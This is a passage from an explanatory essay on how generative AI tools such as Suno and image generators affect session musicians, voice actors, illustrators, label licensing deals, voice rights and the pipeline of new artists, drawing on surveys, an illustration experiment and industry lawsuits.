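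It is unclear how many paid sessions have disappeared, since some of these songwriters would otherwise have used a cheap home demo. The producer A.B. Eastwood says in Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios* that mastering engineers, who prepare finished recordings for release, and other post-production workers are already getting less work.

In 2026, 21 percent of voice actors who answered their trade association's survey said they knew they had lost work to synthetic voices, up from about 15 percent the year before, according to KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs*. The true share could be higher, because clients don't always explain why they stop hiring an actor, or lower, if actors who have lost work are more likely to answer. Actors who imitate celebrities' voices told Aftermath that their work was already shrinking before AI.

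*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, who reported more stress and fewer job opportunities because of AI. Most of them strongly opposed using it, which may have made them quicker to blame it for lost work. The survey is also only a rough guide to visual effects, where employment grew even as computers made each effect cheaper.

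### Can weaker artists catch up?

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (2025), Chen, Gong and colleagues tested how AI changes the gap between stronger and weaker artists. They asked 219 professional and student illustrators to draw two scenes from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. For the second drawing, 168 could use an image generator, while the other 51 worked by hand both times. Experts scored the drawings without knowing who had made them or how.

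Drawings made with AI reached an average score of 53 out of 100 in 15 minutes, a score that took an hour to reach by hand. But AI's advantage shrank as the artists kept working, and it was no longer statistically significant among those who used the full 150 minutes.

AI also made it harder to predict who would do well. The correlation between artists' first and second scores was 0.43 for those who drew by hand both times and 0.13 for those who used AI for the second drawing. Chen and colleagues think AI took over much of the technical drawing, in which the artists had differed most. The weakest quarter of artists improved the most, though not by a statistically significant margin.

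The difference between the two correlations is only borderline statistically significant, and some artists may have done unexpectedly badly because the tool was new to them. The experiment also included no stars, and its limit of two and a half hours ruled out the weeks of work that may separate an excellent illustration from a good one. Chen and colleagues still expect the middle of the market to shrink, because they think companies will either aim for the very best or settle for "good enough".

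AI seems to narrow gaps in musical performance more than gaps in songwriting. The RealClearBooks author attended a Nashville meeting where about fifty songwriters each played a song to a publisher. Several had used Suno, and their recordings sounded like the work of top professionals, but the melodies and lyrics were often poor. The author also describes a touring guitarist whose client sent him a generated guitar part that he wasn't sure he could match.

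A singer famous mainly for technique would therefore be at greater risk than one famous for their songs. But fans may stay loyal to a singer even if others can match them, as Adler's theory predicts.

### What stars and labels can sell

Stars and labels own things that AI companies want, mainly recordings, voices and faces. Suno has admitted in court that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*. The three major labels sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Sony was still suing in August 2026.

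The settlements generally move towards licences for training, and Universal lets its artists choose whether to take part. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026) reports that Udio also stopped its users from downloading songs. That protects streaming royalties, because a song that stays on Udio can't earn a share of Spotify's royalty pool.

Suno had more than two million paying subscribers by February 2026. Even if they were all on the $8-a-month plan, they would bring in about $192 million a year. If Suno paid 30 percent of that for a licence, a share chosen only for illustration, rights owners would receive about $58 million a year.

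That is about 0.5 percent of what Spotify pays out, but more than the $32 million a year that generated music takes from Spotify's royalty pool. Rights owners as a group could therefore gain more from Suno than they lose to dilution on Spotify, while musicians not covered by the deals would only lose money.

If labels divided settlement money by plays, the biggest stars would get most of it, since the top 1.1 percent of tracks had at least 86 percent of plays in 2025. The songwriter Tiffany Red told Planet Money that she doesn't know any good songwriter who fears losing their job to AI. She wants to know what share of a settlement she would get for a song she wrote while signed to Universal.

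Session musicians may get nothing from AI licensing deals. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner for not paying or crediting members who had played on recordings the labels licensed. The labels replied that their existing agreement with the union does not cover payments for AI and asked the court to dismiss the case.

Voice rights favour stars even more. Songwriters now send the country singers Jelly Roll and Dustin Lynch demos sung in synthetic copies of the singers' voices, according to Futurism's *The San Francisco Sound*. These demos help a star judge whether a song suits them before paying for a recording session.

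Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to combat such copies when they are made without the singer's consent. The right to refuse lets a famous singer charge for permission. An unknown singer has the same right but much less bargaining power, because a producer who only needs a pleasant voice can generate a different one. The $15 to $220 that Chinese companies pay unknown actors suggests that the market for faces works in a similar way.

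A virtual concert can sell a star's voice, image and songs together. In ABBA Voyage, which opened in London in 2022, digital versions of the Swedish pop group's four members appear with a live band. The members performed the songs in motion-capture suits, and effects artists built younger versions of them from the recordings, so the show is not generated work. It reportedly cost £140 million, and its arena holds about 3,000 people. If each ticket brought in £70, the producers would need about 670 full houses to recover that sum, before running costs.

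Only an act with a very large following could justify such a risk. If generators make digital performers much cheaper, less famous acts could try it too, but the biggest stars would probably gain most, because a digital singer could fill ten arenas on the same night. Concerts would then work more like recordings, and the top 1 percent of artists already take 60 percent of concert revenue.

### Where the next stars come from

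Even if today's stars do well, the loss of small jobs could reduce the number of good artists later. Composers learn by writing background tracks and music for low-budget games, and they can show that work to larger clients. As those jobs disappear, fewer newcomers can work their way up to big projects, according to Money Today. Composers who only fix generated drafts still learn something, but they get less practice planning a whole piece.

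Suppose 1,000 composers reach a professional level and their quality follows a bell curve. By the earlier formula for the best of many works, the best composer is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If half of them give up at random, the best of the remaining 500 is still about 3.0 above it. But if all 1,000 get less practice and the average falls by half a standard deviation, the best is only about 2.7 above the original average. So the quality of the best composers could fall more if everyone gets less practice than if many of them quit.

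Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to worry that artists who use AI will practice less. Access to AI led the illustrators to stop an average of 24 minutes earlier, and 36 percent of those who used it produced worse final drawings than they had by hand. But two drawings are too few to show how an artist's skill changes over several years, and artists can use the time they save on one picture to start another.

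There is better evidence that newcomers are finding less work, though not all of it concerns artists, and AI may not be the cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another study found no consistent difference between more and less exposed occupations, and a Danish study concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason early-career employment fell.

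Nobody knows yet whether fewer beginners today will mean fewer great artists later, because a composer who starts in 2026 might need ten years to reach the top. If Adler is right that many artists are good enough to be stars, audiences may never notice that there are fewer of them.

Cheap tools also give newcomers other ways to enter the market. The RealClearBooks author worries about session players but expects that a talented teenager will use AI to make songs that reach millions of people who would otherwise never have heard of her. Fortune (2026) describes a songwriter with Parkinson's disease who uses AI to turn his own lyrics and music into demos. He then plays these to session musicians to show them what he has in mind. Leading bluegrass players performed on his album, so in this case AI helped create work for session musicians.

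A few people have also built careers on generated work. The label Hallwood Media signed McCann, who makes AI songs, after one track reached 3 million streams, according to Value the Markets' *The success of AI music creators sparks debate*. At about 0.28 cents a play, those streams were worth roughly $8,400. The solo creator of the Chinese series *Guixu* is a stronger example, because making a science-fiction series used to require a crew.

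These successes show that the new routes exist, but not how many people can use them. A polished demo used to suggest that a songwriter was serious enough to spend thousands of dollars. Now that almost anyone can make one, it no longer helps a publisher choose. At the Nashville meeting, the publisher's representative heard 90 seconds of each song and took copies of about six. If ten times as many people bring good recordings, she will need another way to decide whom to hear, and may rely more on recommendations or an existing following.

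The new routes also pay differently from the old ones. A beginner who writes music for a training video gets a fee even if hardly anyone watches it, but one who releases songs on Spotify earns money only if people play them. AI makes those songs cheaper to produce, but the beginner still needs another way to pay the rent while waiting for an audience.
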